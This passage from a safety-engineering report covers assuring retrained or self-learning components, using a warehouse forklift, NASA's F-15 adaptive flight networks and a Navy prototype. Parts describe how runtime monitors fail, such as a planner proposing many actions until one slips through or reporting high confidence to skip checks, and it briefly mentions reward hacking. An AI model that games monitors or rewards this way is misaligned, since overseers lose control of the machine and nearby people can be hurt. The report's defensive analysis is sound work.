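where m is the number of protected classes, n is the number of images for each and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With five classes, 4,000 images and δ = 0.05, this comes to 5.1 percentage points, and a further term for the model's complexity adds to it. The forklift's detector could fall from 98% to below 93% without violating such a guarantee. To reduce this part to half a percentage point, the maker would need about 424,000 images for each class.

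Five successful runs don't prove that each update preserves the safety property either, since they are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence. When the researchers updated the model twice in a row, accuracy on snowy scenes fell slightly in the second round.

Guarantees about average accuracy also allow negative flips. The maker could protect kneeling people as a separate class, but would then need thousands of pictures of them.

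### Properties that nobody can write down

The most serious objection is that a verifier can't prove a model "detects pedestrians" without an exact description of all the images that contain a pedestrian. Nobody can write that description, so researchers prove other properties instead.

Ugare and colleagues prove that small changes in brightness will not change their image classifiers' answer for a particular picture. In one set of tests, each pixel could change by two levels out of 255. That might protect against camera noise, but replacing an orange vest with a grey jacket changes thousands of pixels by far more. Cheng and Yan's proof covers every image whose features fall within the recorded ranges, but it does not show whether the convolutional layers extract the right features from a bend in the track. A minimum accuracy is the property closest to the forklift's 98% requirement, but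 it depends on a sample of pictures and becomes out of date when the warehouse changes.

Proof is therefore better suited to components with a few inputs that have a clear physical meaning, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks and the forklift's speed controller. Engineers can write down when the forklift must stop, retrain the controller to drive more smoothly, and prove again each month that it obeys the stopping rule. They can also prove such a rule about a monitor placed around the learned component, so they don't have to verify the component itself. For the pedestrian detector, a proof might replace some robustness tests, but the maker would still need to test how many people the detector finds.

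### The pattern and its defeating conditions

The top claim of this argument pattern is that every version in use has the stated safety property. The maker supports it either by proving the property for each new version or by proving it once for a region of parameter values and checking that the parameters never leave that region. To show that the forklift is safe, the safety case also needs all of the following claims.

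| Claim | What would defeat it |
|---|---|
| The property rules out the hazard. | The controller stops for every obstacle the scanner reports, but the scanner is too high to detect someone kneeling. |
| Inputs stay within the range that the proof assumes. | The maker fits a new scanner whose readings go outside the old range. |
| The proof applies to the software on the truck. | The truck's computer rounds the parameters and moves them out of the region. |
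| Nothing outside the proof has changed. | Training also alters the running averages that some networks use to rescale their values. |
| The new version does its job in the new conditions. | The limits on training prevent the detector from learning to recognise grey jackets. |

Wołczyk and colleagues avoided the problem with running averages by choosing networks that don't use them, and suggested that freezing the averages after the first task might also work. Rounding can cause a failure even in the two-input model. If an update moves all three parameters to the top of their permitted ranges and the computer stores them to two decimal places, they become 0.47, 0.37 and 0.17, and the highest output is 1.01. The maker should therefore check the parameters as the truck stores them, or shrink the permitted region by the largest possible rounding error.

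## Keep the learning component outside the safety case

Engineers don't have to prove anything about a learned component if the machine around it stays safe whatever the component does. In an approach called runtime assurance, they place a monitor between the component and the machinery, and a simple fallback takes over when the monitor calculates that danger is close. The safety case covers the monitor and the fallback, so the maker can retrain the component, or let it learn in service, without writing a new case each time. Runtime assurance suits components that control movement, and NASA has used a version of it on an aircraft whose neural networks learned in flight. It is much harder to apply to the forklift's pedestrian detector, because the monitor then needs its own way to find people.

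### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, trace it to a 1998 paper on upgrading control systems safely while they run, so its inventors had changing software in mind from the start. On the forklift, it could protect people from mistakes by the learned speed controller:

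1. The learned controller proposes a speed. Nobody has proved anything about this proposal.
2. The monitor reads the truck's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle. It then calculates the worst position the truck could be in by the time of the next check.
3. If the fallback could still stop the truck from that position, the proposal goes to the motor. If not, the monitor gives control to the fallback.
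4. The fallback brakes. Engineers have proved in advance that it can stop the truck in time from every state in which it might take over.

The design depends on the last step, which holds only if the monitor switches early enough. Suppose the truck is moving at 2 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. With the same reaction time and brakes as the factory vehicle described earlier, it needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor waits until exactly 2 metres remain, it may switch too late, because the learned controller could speed up between checks. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second and the motor can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, the truck could travel another 0.21 metres and reach 2.1 metres per second before the next check. It would then need 2.15 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch while at least 2.36 metres remain.

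This calculation uses the strength of the motor and brakes but nothing about the learned controller, so it can be invalidated by changes to the forklift but not by retraining the controller. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure may change how a system moves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. If the forklift's brakes wear until they slow it at 1.5 metres per second squared instead of 2, the monitor needs to switch at 2.73 metres. If it still switches at 2.36 metres, the forklift will overshoot by 37 centimetres.

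Some engineers prefer a safety filter, which changes the learned controller's command only as much as necessary. A common type uses a control barrier function, h, which measures how far the system is from danger. Here h could be the distance the truck has to spare beyond what it needs for stopping. The filter permits only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −k × h,

where k is a constant that the engineers choose. With k = 0.5 per second and 1 metre to spare, the margin may shrink by up to half a metre per second. With 20 centimetres to spare, it may shrink by only 10 centimetres per second, and with nothing to spare it may not shrink at all. The truck therefore slows smoothly where Simplex would brake hard. As Wan and colleagues note, the guarantee requires a correct model of the system and complete knowledge of its current state.

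### How NASA limited a network that learned in flight

In 2006, NASA pilots at Edwards, California, flew a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks that learned during the flight. The project, the Intelligent Flight Control System, aimed to help pilots land damaged aircraft. The networks were tiny by today's standards. The one for pitch (nose-up and nose-down movement) had seven adjustable weights, which the software could update 80 times a second. Each network measured how far the aircraft's response differed from the intended one and added a correction to the ordinary control commands.

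NASA's engineers treated the networks as experimental software that might fail at any moment. Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS* describes a "limited authority system" in which the networks ran on a separate single-channel computer, while the control laws ran on four redundant channels. The engineers capped the size of the weights. They also added dead zones to keep the networks from learning from small errors, and set these at 120% of the errors seen in simulated flights of a healthy aircraft. If the aircraft left a set range of speeds, angles and accelerations, the system disconnected the networks and returned to conventional control.

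That last protection was too slow. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues simulated a faulty network that suddenly commanded a steep climb and kept commanding it. The monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, six times the acceleration of gravity, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test of sideways acceleration, the monitor never reacted. It should have checked whether the fallback could still prevent trouble instead of whether the aircraft was already in trouble.

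The engineers therefore added a "floating limiter" that monitored the network's commands. Commands could change rapidly within a narrow window, but the window itself could move only slowly, so the network could make small corrections quickly and large ones only slowly. If a command pressed against the edge of the window, the limiter slowed it, signalled the network to stop learning and started a timer. After 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the direction of movement, it disconnected the network. In the simulated steep climb, the limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g.

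Larson and colleagues then looked for the worst moment at which a network could fail. They simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly and inserted the faulty command half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre gave 40 tests. NASA did not fly in conditions where a failure would load any measured part of the airframe beyond 80% of its design limit. It made exceptions only when further analysis showed that the simulated pilot inputs had contributed to the load and new runs stayed within the limit.

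In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe a proposed monitor that would have calculated the loads on the airframe during flight and used them as a safety limit. It never flew because the calculation needed more memory than the flight computer had. They later concluded that it would have been unsuitable anyway, because they kept having to correct its limits after comparing them with measurements. A monitor based on an inaccurate model can be as hard to assure as the component it monitors.

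### What the pilots and engineers found

The engineers simulated damage to the aircraft in two sets of tests. In one, they made it less stable by changing how its canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, responded to the angle of the airflow. In the other, they froze the left half of the horizontal tail, which helps control both pitch and roll.

The networks helped with the loss of stability. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured the phase margin, which is how much extra lag a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. In the most severe condition flown with learning, the margin was 17 degrees without the networks and 46 degrees with them. But the networks' weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, and one reached its cap. Bosworth warned that continued learning could eventually make the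 control system interact badly with vibrations in the airframe.

The results with the frozen tail were mixed. The pilots rated the handling on a scale from 1, the best, to 10. With the tail frozen two degrees from its normal position, the first pilot's rating for precise formation flying improved from 3 to 2 when the network was on. The second pilot gave a 3 without the network, but with it he gave a 4 for pitch and a 7 for roll, because the aircraft had begun to rock from side to side as he tried to correct it. In another frozen-tail test, he said the unwanted link between pitch and roll "was worse and far more noticeable" with the network on.

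In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking mainly to one weight in the pitch network. They calculated that a larger value for a weight in the roll network would have cured it. The roll network could not learn this value because the errors were too small to get past its dead zone, which the engineers had added for safety.

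The floating limiter was not designed to catch such a fault either, because it reacted to commands that persisted in one direction. A command that moves back and forth inside the window can pass. A mathematical proof showed that the controller's errors and weights would stay within bounds, but an aircraft can be very hard to fly even when its oscillations stay within bounds.

The engineers then redesigned the networks by changing the inputs, shrinking the dead zones and slowing the learning during abrupt manoeuvres. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that, with the tail frozen in its normal position, the average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without learning, 5 with the first networks and 3 with the new ones. They caution that a definitive rating would need more data. In one rolling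 manoeuvre, the new networks cut the largest error from about 14 degrees per second to 7.

These flights are good evidence that engineers can protect an aircraft from some failures of a component that changes 80 times a second, without approving each set of weights. Pilots had no unnecessary disconnections in normal flying and only a few in aggressive flying. But the protection was less independent of the learner than it is meant to be in Simplex. NASA ran a full set of tests on the redesigned software before it flew. The engineers also tuned the floating limiter separately for each type and size of failure, which was possible because they had chosen the failures themselves. After real damage, nobody could tell the limiter the type and size of the failure. The conventional controls might not work well then either, because in these tests they always took over an undamaged aircraft.

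### Why checking one proposal at a time is not enough

The F-15's networks issued one command at a time. Many newer systems propose an action, then propose another if the monitor rejects the first. Wan and colleagues show that repeated proposals can defeat a monitor that seems reliable.

Suppose the monitor wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5% of the time. A learned planner on the forklift suggests ten routes through a crowded aisle, one after another, and all ten are unsafe. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of them is

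1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With 50 routes, the chance is 92%. This can happen even if the planner is well trained and not malicious, as long as it keeps trying routes. The chance also depends on how the monitor's errors are related. With ten routes, it stays at 5% if the monitor makes the same mistake on all of them or on none, and rises to 50% if its mistakes never coincide.

Retraining the planner can make this worse even if nobody changes the monitor. If the new planner offers more routes than the old one, the risk rises, although every test report on the monitor is still correct.

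In Wan and colleagues' solution, the monitor works out the whole set of acceptable actions before it checks any proposal. The maker has to limit the chance that this set contains even one unsafe action. For the forklift, the monitor might calculate from the distance ahead that every speed up to 1.2 metres per second is safe. The learned controller can propose any number of speeds, but only those within the set reach the motor. If the set contains no unsafe speed, any speed the controller picks from it is safe, however the controller was trained.

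They prove that the chance of a safety violation over a whole period of operation is at most

Γ + Σε + η.

Γ is the chance that the truck's true situation ever falls outside the range the monitor allows for. Each ε is the chance that the monitor miscalculates the safe set in one decision, and Σε is their sum. The last term, η, is the remaining risk in the original design, such as the fallback failing. The formula has no term for the learned component, so the guarantee still holds if that component is retrained or replaced, or even if it searches for the monitor's mistakes.

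The middle term can grow quickly. A truck that makes ten decisions a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift, so a one-in-a-million chance of error in each would add 29 percentage points to the limit. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the safe set by fixed rules with no random sampling, which makes every ε zero. The only remaining statistical uncertainty is in the monitor's estimate of its surroundings.

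The theorem depends on several assumptions that a retrained component could break:

- The learned component has no way to reach the motor except through the monitor. A service mode that lets it drive directly would remove the guarantee.
- The component can't talk the monitor into relaxing its rules. If the monitor skips a check whenever the planner reports high confidence, a planner that always reports high confidence will escape the checks.
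- Engineers have separately shown that the fallback works from every state in which the monitor may use it.
- The monitor's estimate of its surroundings is reliable however the component behaves. The maker can't simply measure the scanner's errors while the old controller is driving, because a new one may take the truck round corners faster or into dustier aisles.

Wan and colleagues show that if the set contains an unsafe action, some learner could choose it, so a guarantee that covers every learner must control errors in the whole set. They do not claim that this is the only way to make a system safe. Simplex is a special case of their result, with one proposal at a time, a complete view of the situation and a fixed switching rule.

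### When the monitor cannot tell two situations apart

A second theorem limits how good any monitor can be when its sensors give an incomplete view. Suppose a sheet of plastic wrap hangs from a pallet beside the forklift's route. If there is nobody behind it, driving past at full speed is safe. If someone is crouching behind it, driving past is unsafe. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

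Here α is the chance that the monitor permits an unsafe action when the person is there, and β is the chance that it prevents the truck from driving on when nobody is. The last number, δ, measures how well the sensor readings distinguish the two situations. It is 0 if the readings follow the same pattern in both and 1 if the two sets of readings never overlap.

If δ is 0.9 and the maker accepts an α of 1%, the monitor must hold the truck back on at least 9% of the occasions when the way is clear. The minimum rises to 39% if δ is 0.6, and to 99% if the sensors can't distinguish the situations at all. The maker can improve this trade-off only with better information, for example from a second scanner at another angle; retraining the learned component doesn't change it.

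The theorem makes few assumptions. It treats the situation as fixed while the monitor makes one decision, and it applies to any given way of collecting readings and acting on them, whatever the pattern of sensor noise. It doesn't rule out safe operation, because the warehouse could put up a barrier to keep people from getting behind the pallet, or the truck could pass slowly enough to be safe in both situations. If neither is possible, the truck has to use its fallback.

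### Safe use without a safe model

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) applies the same idea to whole industries. It argues that engineers often try to prove that an AI component is safe when they could design the system so that safety doesn't depend on that component. Nuclear power plants have separate systems that shut the reactor down, and railway signals change to "stop" when equipment detects a fault. A learned component could improve efficiency in either setting without taking over these safety functions.

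They make the same argument about cars. AI can provide adaptive cruise control and warn about vehicles in a blind spot, while simpler equipment prevents accidents. A car could follow a cable under the road to stay in its lane, and use radar or laser sensors and a few fixed rules to avoid collisions.

They describe two ways to add AI to a working system. In the first, the system already has an independent safety function, such as a reactor's shutdown system. The engineers keep the old controller as a backup so that the AI doesn't trigger shutdowns too often. They need to show only that neither the AI nor its monitor can interfere with the safety function. In the second, the old controller was responsible for safety. The engineers then have to show that the monitor switches back to the old controller in time, that this controller can recover from the situation it takes over, and that neither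 the AI nor the monitor can make it fail. Whether this works depends on how quickly the system can become dangerous.

Since neither argument describes what the AI has learned, Winther and Fredriksen conclude that the AI could continue learning in service. In their view, its mistakes would mostly trigger the safety function and make the system less reliable, which is a smaller problem than making it unsafe.

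This is convincing for a reactor, which can shut down while engineers investigate, but less so for a car on a motorway, where braking hard for a plastic bag could cause a rear-end crash. Their lane-keeping example would require a cable under every road, and they acknowledge that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving. They offer no experiment or completed safety case for a learning system. The paper is most useful as advice to look for a simpler safety function before trying to assure the model.

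### Why a pedestrian detector is harder

A monitor can check a proposed speed against the distance ahead because the two measurements come from different places. The forklift's pedestrian detector, however, reports on the distance ahead, for example that the aisle is empty, so the monitor has to detect people itself to check that report. If it uses the same camera and another learned detector, the maker has to assure the second detector and gains little. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes Simplex for machines that contain large AI models, but warns that perception errors carry through to the description of the world that such protections rely on.

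A laser scanner is a reasonable alternative because it measures distance directly and doesn't have to recognise a person. The truck stops if anything is too close. The maker can test the scanner once and retrain the camera's detector every month without affecting the scanner.

The drawback is that the truck also stops for things that were never in danger. The earlier switching distance of 2.36 metres assumed a stationary obstacle. Because the scanner can't recognise people, the distance has to allow for anything ahead being a person walking towards the truck. The truck needs 1.65 seconds to stop, including the time until the next check. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about 2.5 metres in that time, so the switching distance roughly doubles, to 4.8 metres. In a busy warehouse, the area within that distance will often contain pallet corners, loose wrap and people about to turn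 into another aisle.

If this caused 300 unnecessary stops a day and each took 20 seconds, the truck would lose 100 minutes, or about 10% of a 16-hour day. At 1 metre per second, the switching distance would fall to 2.7 metres and the truck would stop less often, but every journey would take longer. A maker would have to count the stops in real warehouses, because the number depends heavily on the layout.

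If the maker let the camera's detector cancel a stop when it classified the object as a pallet with high confidence, the detector would become part of the safety case again, because a single misclassification could remove the protection. The detector can still help safely by recognising people from farther away and slowing the truck early, so that the scanner seldom has to stop it.

The safety case also can't rely on the detector finding 98% of pedestrians. Suppose the scanner fails to stop the truck in one encounter out of 1,000. If the maker counts on the detector to find 490 of the day's 500 pedestrians, the scanner has to handle only the other ten, and both fail together about once in 100 days if their failures are independent. If the detector is outside the safety case, the scanner has to handle all 500, and the calculated rate is one failure every two days. The maker then needs a scanner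 50 times as reliable to claim the same level of safety. If it uses the 98% to justify a cheaper scanner, the claim will again depend on evidence that each retraining puts in doubt.

A scanner cannot prevent a collision if a person appears inside the truck's stopping distance. A truck moving at 2 metres per second cannot stop in time if someone steps out from behind a rack and freezes one metre ahead. The maker has to prevent that situation, for example by limiting the truck to 1 metre per second near blind corners, because at that speed it can stop in just under a metre.

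### The pattern

The top claim of this argument pattern is that the forklift is acceptably safe in the warehouse as described, whatever its learned components do.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned components can move the truck only through the monitor. | Inspection of the wiring and software, and separate computers | A larger model shares the monitor's computer and delays its checks. |
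| The monitor measures the surroundings well enough. | Scanner tests with dust, dark clothing and people who are kneeling | The truck carries a wide load that extends beyond the area the scanner covers. |
| The monitor switches in time, even after the worst possible command. | Calculations and tests at every permitted speed and load | The brakes have worn since the engineers calculated the switching distance. |
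| The fallback leads to a safe state. | Braking tests and a review of where the truck may stop | Hard braking on a ramp tips the load onto someone. |
| No other claim relies on the learned components. | A search of the safety case for their test results | Engineers cite the detector's 98% to justify a less reliable scanner. |
| Staff leave the protection switched on. | Records of stops and of changes to the monitor's settings | A new version causes so many stops that a supervisor shrinks the scanner's area. |

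Retraining can directly affect the first and last claims, so the maker still has to check the new version's use of the computer and count its stops. Both checks are much quicker than a full assessment.

The maker can test most of the pattern by installing components that behave badly, much as NASA inserted faulty commands into its simulations. One replacement controller would always command full speed, and another would make sharp turns with a raised load. The replacement detector would always report an empty aisle. If the truck still stops for test dummies throughout the warehouse, the result also applies to later versions of the controller and the detector. The maker would have to repeat the tests after changing the brakes, the scanner or the layout of the warehouse.

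## Assure the learning process and keep the safety case live

Some makers will want to change a model faster than anyone can assess it. Suppose the forklift's maker retrains the pedestrian detector every night on the day's pictures. By the time engineers finished a one-week assessment of Monday's version, seven newer versions would be waiting. Engineers can't take every version through AMLAS, but they can examine the process that produces them, including the rules for choosing data, the training software, the tests and the release procedure. In the safety case, the maker argues that this process seldom produces an unsafe version, and would find and remove one before it did much harm. Because the detector and the warehouse both keep changing, the maker also has to update the safety case with data from the working trucks. The FAA leaned towards this position when it concluded that assuring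 models that learn in flight would have to include assuring the learning itself.

### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed connecting a safety case to data from the system in use, so that confidence in its claims can rise or fall after approval. Habli's slides on that paper, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, describe four activities that engineers repeat throughout the system's life. They identify what they are least sure of in the safety case, monitor quantities related to it, analyse how the results affect their confidence, and respond.

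Some of the most useful quantities can be measured without knowing whether the detector was right. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, the engineers of a driverless factory vehicle argue that false alarms are only a nuisance, because whatever is following the vehicle will keep far enough back to avoid hitting it when it stops unnecessarily. If the forklift's maker used this argument, the trucks could measure the distances between them. A manager who made the trucks follow one another more closely would invalidate the claim even though the detector hadn't changed, and the maker could see this in the measurements the same day. Hawkins and Conmy, in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, suggest a systematic way to find such quantities. Engineers write down how someone might challenge each claim, then monitor for evidence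 that would support the challenge.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, show how to revise confidence, using an aircraft that taxis itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position on the runway from camera images, and a safeguard disconnects the network when its estimates go wrong. In their invented figures, the safeguard works in 24 of 32 flight tests, so the engineers start with an estimate of 75%. To clear the runway sooner, the operator then lets the aircraft stray farther before the safeguard acts, and it fails in 4 of the next 10 operations. The new estimate is

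(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71%.

The engineers put this figure into a model of the aircraft's overall risk. The calculated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, which is still in the same official risk category. When the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, the chance reaches 24 in 100,000, 15 times the original, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margin "practical drift".

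Four failures in ten operations is twice the limit that the engineers had set for the safeguard, yet the estimate falls only from 75% to 71% because the 32 earlier tests outweigh the 10 new operations. This would be a bigger problem for the forklift, since most of the earlier tests would have been run on detectors that the maker had already replaced.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, make confidence respond faster to bad news. They divide it into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r good observations and s bad ones,

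belief = r / (r + s + 2),

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2),

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Their example is a detector for the cones around roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. During simulated driving, software examines ten frames at a time and counts a frame as bad if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Adding three bad frames and seven good ones to the totals would lower belief only to 0.955, so Herd and colleagues apply a penalty that immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief. Belief then recovers slowly as good frames accumulate.

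Because of the penalty, the result is a warning signal rather than the probability that the claim is true, so engineers would have to find sensible thresholds by experiment. Ten consecutive frames may also show much the same scene, which would make them weaker evidence than ten separate encounters. The simulator provides the position of every cone, but a real vehicle would need another way to identify what its detector had missed.

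### Who acts on a warning

Software can do part of the work of keeping the safety case current. In one of Habli's examples, software removes parts of the argument when traffic becomes denser than those parts assume. In another, it creates an urgent task for an engineer when confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, and the engineer inspects the evidence for that claim.

The maker has to decide beforehand what the forklifts should do while the engineer is working, because neither rule covers this. For example, the trucks could slow to walking pace whenever certain claims lose their support. Herd and colleagues expect fleet operators to watch the trends and restrict the system, while engineers collect data and retrain the model. They think regulators may prefer periodic summaries and a record of decisions to a live feed. They also suggest waiting until a drop in confidence has lasted for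 a set period before acting, so the system doesn't keep switching back and forth. Waiting is sensible before retraining a detector, but someone could get hurt if a truck is slow to reduce its speed.

There is little practical experience with any of this. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, December 2025), a paper on robots that work alongside people, reports that practical applications "remain scarce". New rules for driverless vehicles may produce more. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case and keep monitoring and reporting on their vehicles in service. They also need an audited safety management system covering the driving system's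 whole life (UN News, 2026). In March, a co-chair of the working group said the drafts relied more on these measures than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. A May document listed on the same site still had "system updates and thresholds" among the topics for discussion, so the rules on updates may need more work.

### From the day's pictures to a new detector

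A maker that relies on its process needs controls at each step from collecting a picture to driving with a detector trained on it. The forklift's maker would need six such controls.

The first step is admitting new data. Each picture needs a label from something other than the detector being trained, such as a person or the laser scanner, and the maker can limit how many pictures come from any one truck or shift. The maker also sets some pictures aside for testing. This step produces a record of which pictures went into each version, along with evidence about the labels. If people check 300 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes, the maker can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. The check doesn't show whether the pictures include enough people who are kneeling.

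Next, the maker trains the detector every night using the same software, settings and proportions of old and new pictures. This produces a training record and lets the maker test the process itself. The maker can replay 100 past nights, train a detector for each and fully assess all 100. If none is unsafe, and the nights are independent and typical, the maker can be 95% confident that the process produces unsafe versions less than 3% of the time. At one version a night, that still allows up to eleven unsafe versions a year. In practice the evidence would be weaker, because detectors from neighbouring nights are trained on nearly the same pictures and may share faults.

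The acceptance test provides the first evidence specific to tonight's version. It has to be automatic and finish by morning, so it can't replace a full assessment. If it caught nine in ten unsafe versions, about one a year would still pass. The maker can measure how many it catches by running it on deliberately bad detectors, as an assessor would before authorising a change plan.

A version that passes then runs in shadow mode, where it receives the same live camera images as the current detector but can't affect the truck. With all twenty trucks taking part, the maker can compare the two detectors on 10,000 encounters a day. If they disagree on 1%, reviewers have 100 encounters a day to check, and each person whom only the current detector found is a negative flip. Shadow mode tests the new version in today's warehouse instead of on last month's pictures. But comparing the two detectors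 can't reveal a person whom both missed, or show how people would react to a truck that braked later or more often.

Limited release fills that second gap. The maker installs the new version on two trucks, perhaps at reduced speed, and records stops, near misses and disagreements between the detector and the laser scanner. These records are the first evidence of how the new detector works as part of a moving truck. If shadow mode and limited release each last a week, however, the maker will have trained fourteen newer versions before the first one reaches the whole fleet. The maker could keep many versions in progress at once, but then the two trucks would run each one for only a few hours. It would be more realistic to train every night and release a version every two weeks.

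The last control is rollback, which means returning to an earlier version. The evidence that it works is a timed rehearsal that ends when every truck is running the old detector again, including any that were charging or out of radio contact. The maker must also find and remove the pictures that caused the fault, or the next night's training may bring it back. If each version starts from the previous version's parameters, every version trained since the fault appeared may have inherited it, so the maker has to restart training from a version that predates the fault.

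### The US Navy's prototype

A model that learns while it works has no nightly version that engineers can hold back, but they can create a separate version by keeping two copies of its parameters. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023) describes a prototype of this kind that Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues built for the US Navy, which wants automatic deck tracking on aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships.

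The prototype uses several small image classifiers trained on different data. A separate network, the manager, weighs their answers according to measures of trust, such as how much an image resembles a classifier's training images and how far its first choice is ahead of its second. Each classifier has an active set of weights, which keeps learning, and a reserve set, which stays the same until the software replaces it with the active set. The software makes the replacement only if all three of these conditions hold:

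1. A human supervisor approves, unless the operators have switched off this requirement.
2. The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
3. The current weights fail those standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and the operators have told the system to maximise performance.

Unless the operators choose to maximise performance, weights that are still good enough stay in place. This avoids the risk of an update that would bring only a small improvement.

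One monitor detects unfamiliar images. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The reconstruction is usually poor when the image is unlike those the network trained on. Another monitor checks the trust measures against set limits and runs a stored set of test images to detect forgetting. It can alert users, start retraining or shut the system down. Neither monitor can measure accuracy on live images because those images are unlabelled, so Goodman and colleagues use the trust measures as a substitute.

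The prototype was tested on small greyscale images of digits, rotated and blurred with random noise, as a stand-in for images of a carrier deck. One classifier, trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, classified all the digits correctly at 10 to 20 degrees but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. The autoencoder's errors grew as the digits were rotated further beyond its training range, so these errors gave a useful warning of unfamiliar images.

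The researchers then trained the system on digits rotated by up to 20 degrees and kept rotating the incoming ones, averaging the results over three runs. When the images changed quickly, retraining made no significant difference. When they changed slowly, a system that retrained and quickly replaced its old training data stayed more accurate well beyond its original range. Between time steps 50 and 60, the monitor flagged a system that replaced its data slowly and another that did not adapt.

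These results suggest that the system can adapt only to changes below a certain speed, but they don't establish that speed. The paper gives the quick change as 10 degrees per step and the slow change as 5 to 20 degrees per step, so the two overlap. The system also adds images to its training data when it is confident of their labels. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so the system could add it with the wrong label and learn the error. The stored test would reveal this only if it included upside-down digits.

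Goodman and colleagues left the certifier for later experiments. It would use simulated future images to predict how likely the system is to fail and when, and therefore how long it can safely keep running. Without the certifier, the prototype can swap weights and raise alarms but has no tested way to justify the next period of operation. The planned experiments with more realistic images also matter, because a deck in rain and glare can change in many more ways than a digit that only rotates.

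### An argument for a series of versions

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer an argument pattern for systems that change continually, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern. Its top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. Four things support the claim:

- The maker followed a formal change procedure.
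- The new version is not significantly worse than the previous one or an alternative system.
- Safety indicators in service are within limits that the maker set in advance.
- Records show that someone revalidated and approved the updated safety case.

The comparison between versions needs to be stricter because, like the Chinese rule for medical devices, it lets a maker pass by running a test too small to detect a difference. Small losses can also add up. If the forklift's detector finds 98.6% of pedestrians and each nightly version is 0.2 percentage points worse than the one before, it will fall below 98% on the fourth night, although no single night's loss would attract attention.

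Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this effect, which drug researchers call bio-creep. They simulated makers who proposed one change after another, including harmful ones. One simple policy required each new version to be acceptable compared with the version in use, and another required it to be acceptable compared with the original. Accuracy regularly declined under policies like these, because each test had some chance of approving a bad version and the number of tests was unlimited. Feng and colleagues also designed policies that control the rate of bad approvals over the whole series of tests, which reduced the decline while still approving most useful changes.

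Their guarantee assumes that the patients and the source of the data stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such methods lose their error control when the data changes over time. Yet changing data is often the reason for retraining. The forklift's maker, for example, couldn't rely on the guarantee after the staff started wearing different clothes.

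Lee and colleagues do not test the pattern. Their case study, an AI system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts, uses a different pattern. The table adapts the first pattern to the forklift, with a stricter comparison and two added claims, one about the process and one about limiting harm.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The process seldom produces an unsafe version. | Full assessments of detectors from replayed nights | The warehouse changes in a way that none of those nights included. |
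| The maker followed the process for this version. | Records of the pictures, the training run and the tests | Someone adds a batch of unchecked pictures to fix an urgent problem. |
| This version finds at least 98% of pedestrians. | A test on recent pictures that is large enough to show this with confidence, and a comparison with a fixed earlier version | The test contains too few people who are kneeling. |
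| The trucks' safety indicators are within their limits. | Near misses, stops and disagreements with the laser scanner | The scanner and the detector miss the same people. |
| A responsible person has approved the updated safety case. | A dated decision with reasons | The person approves every version without reading the results. |
| The maker can limit the harm from a bad version. | Records of limited release and timed rollback rehearsals | The last good version no longer suits the warehouse. |

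### Models without a fixed data set or version

In reinforcement learning, the learning process matters even before a model enters service, because the model creates its own training data through trial and error. AMLAS-RL, the version of AMLAS described in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, therefore replaces the data sets in stage 3 with plans for training, internal testing and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see. After deployment, engineers record whole sequences of behaviour instead of single errors, since a series of reasonable-looking moves can end in a crash. The records may also reveal reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a delivery vehicle might learn to always drive in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load.

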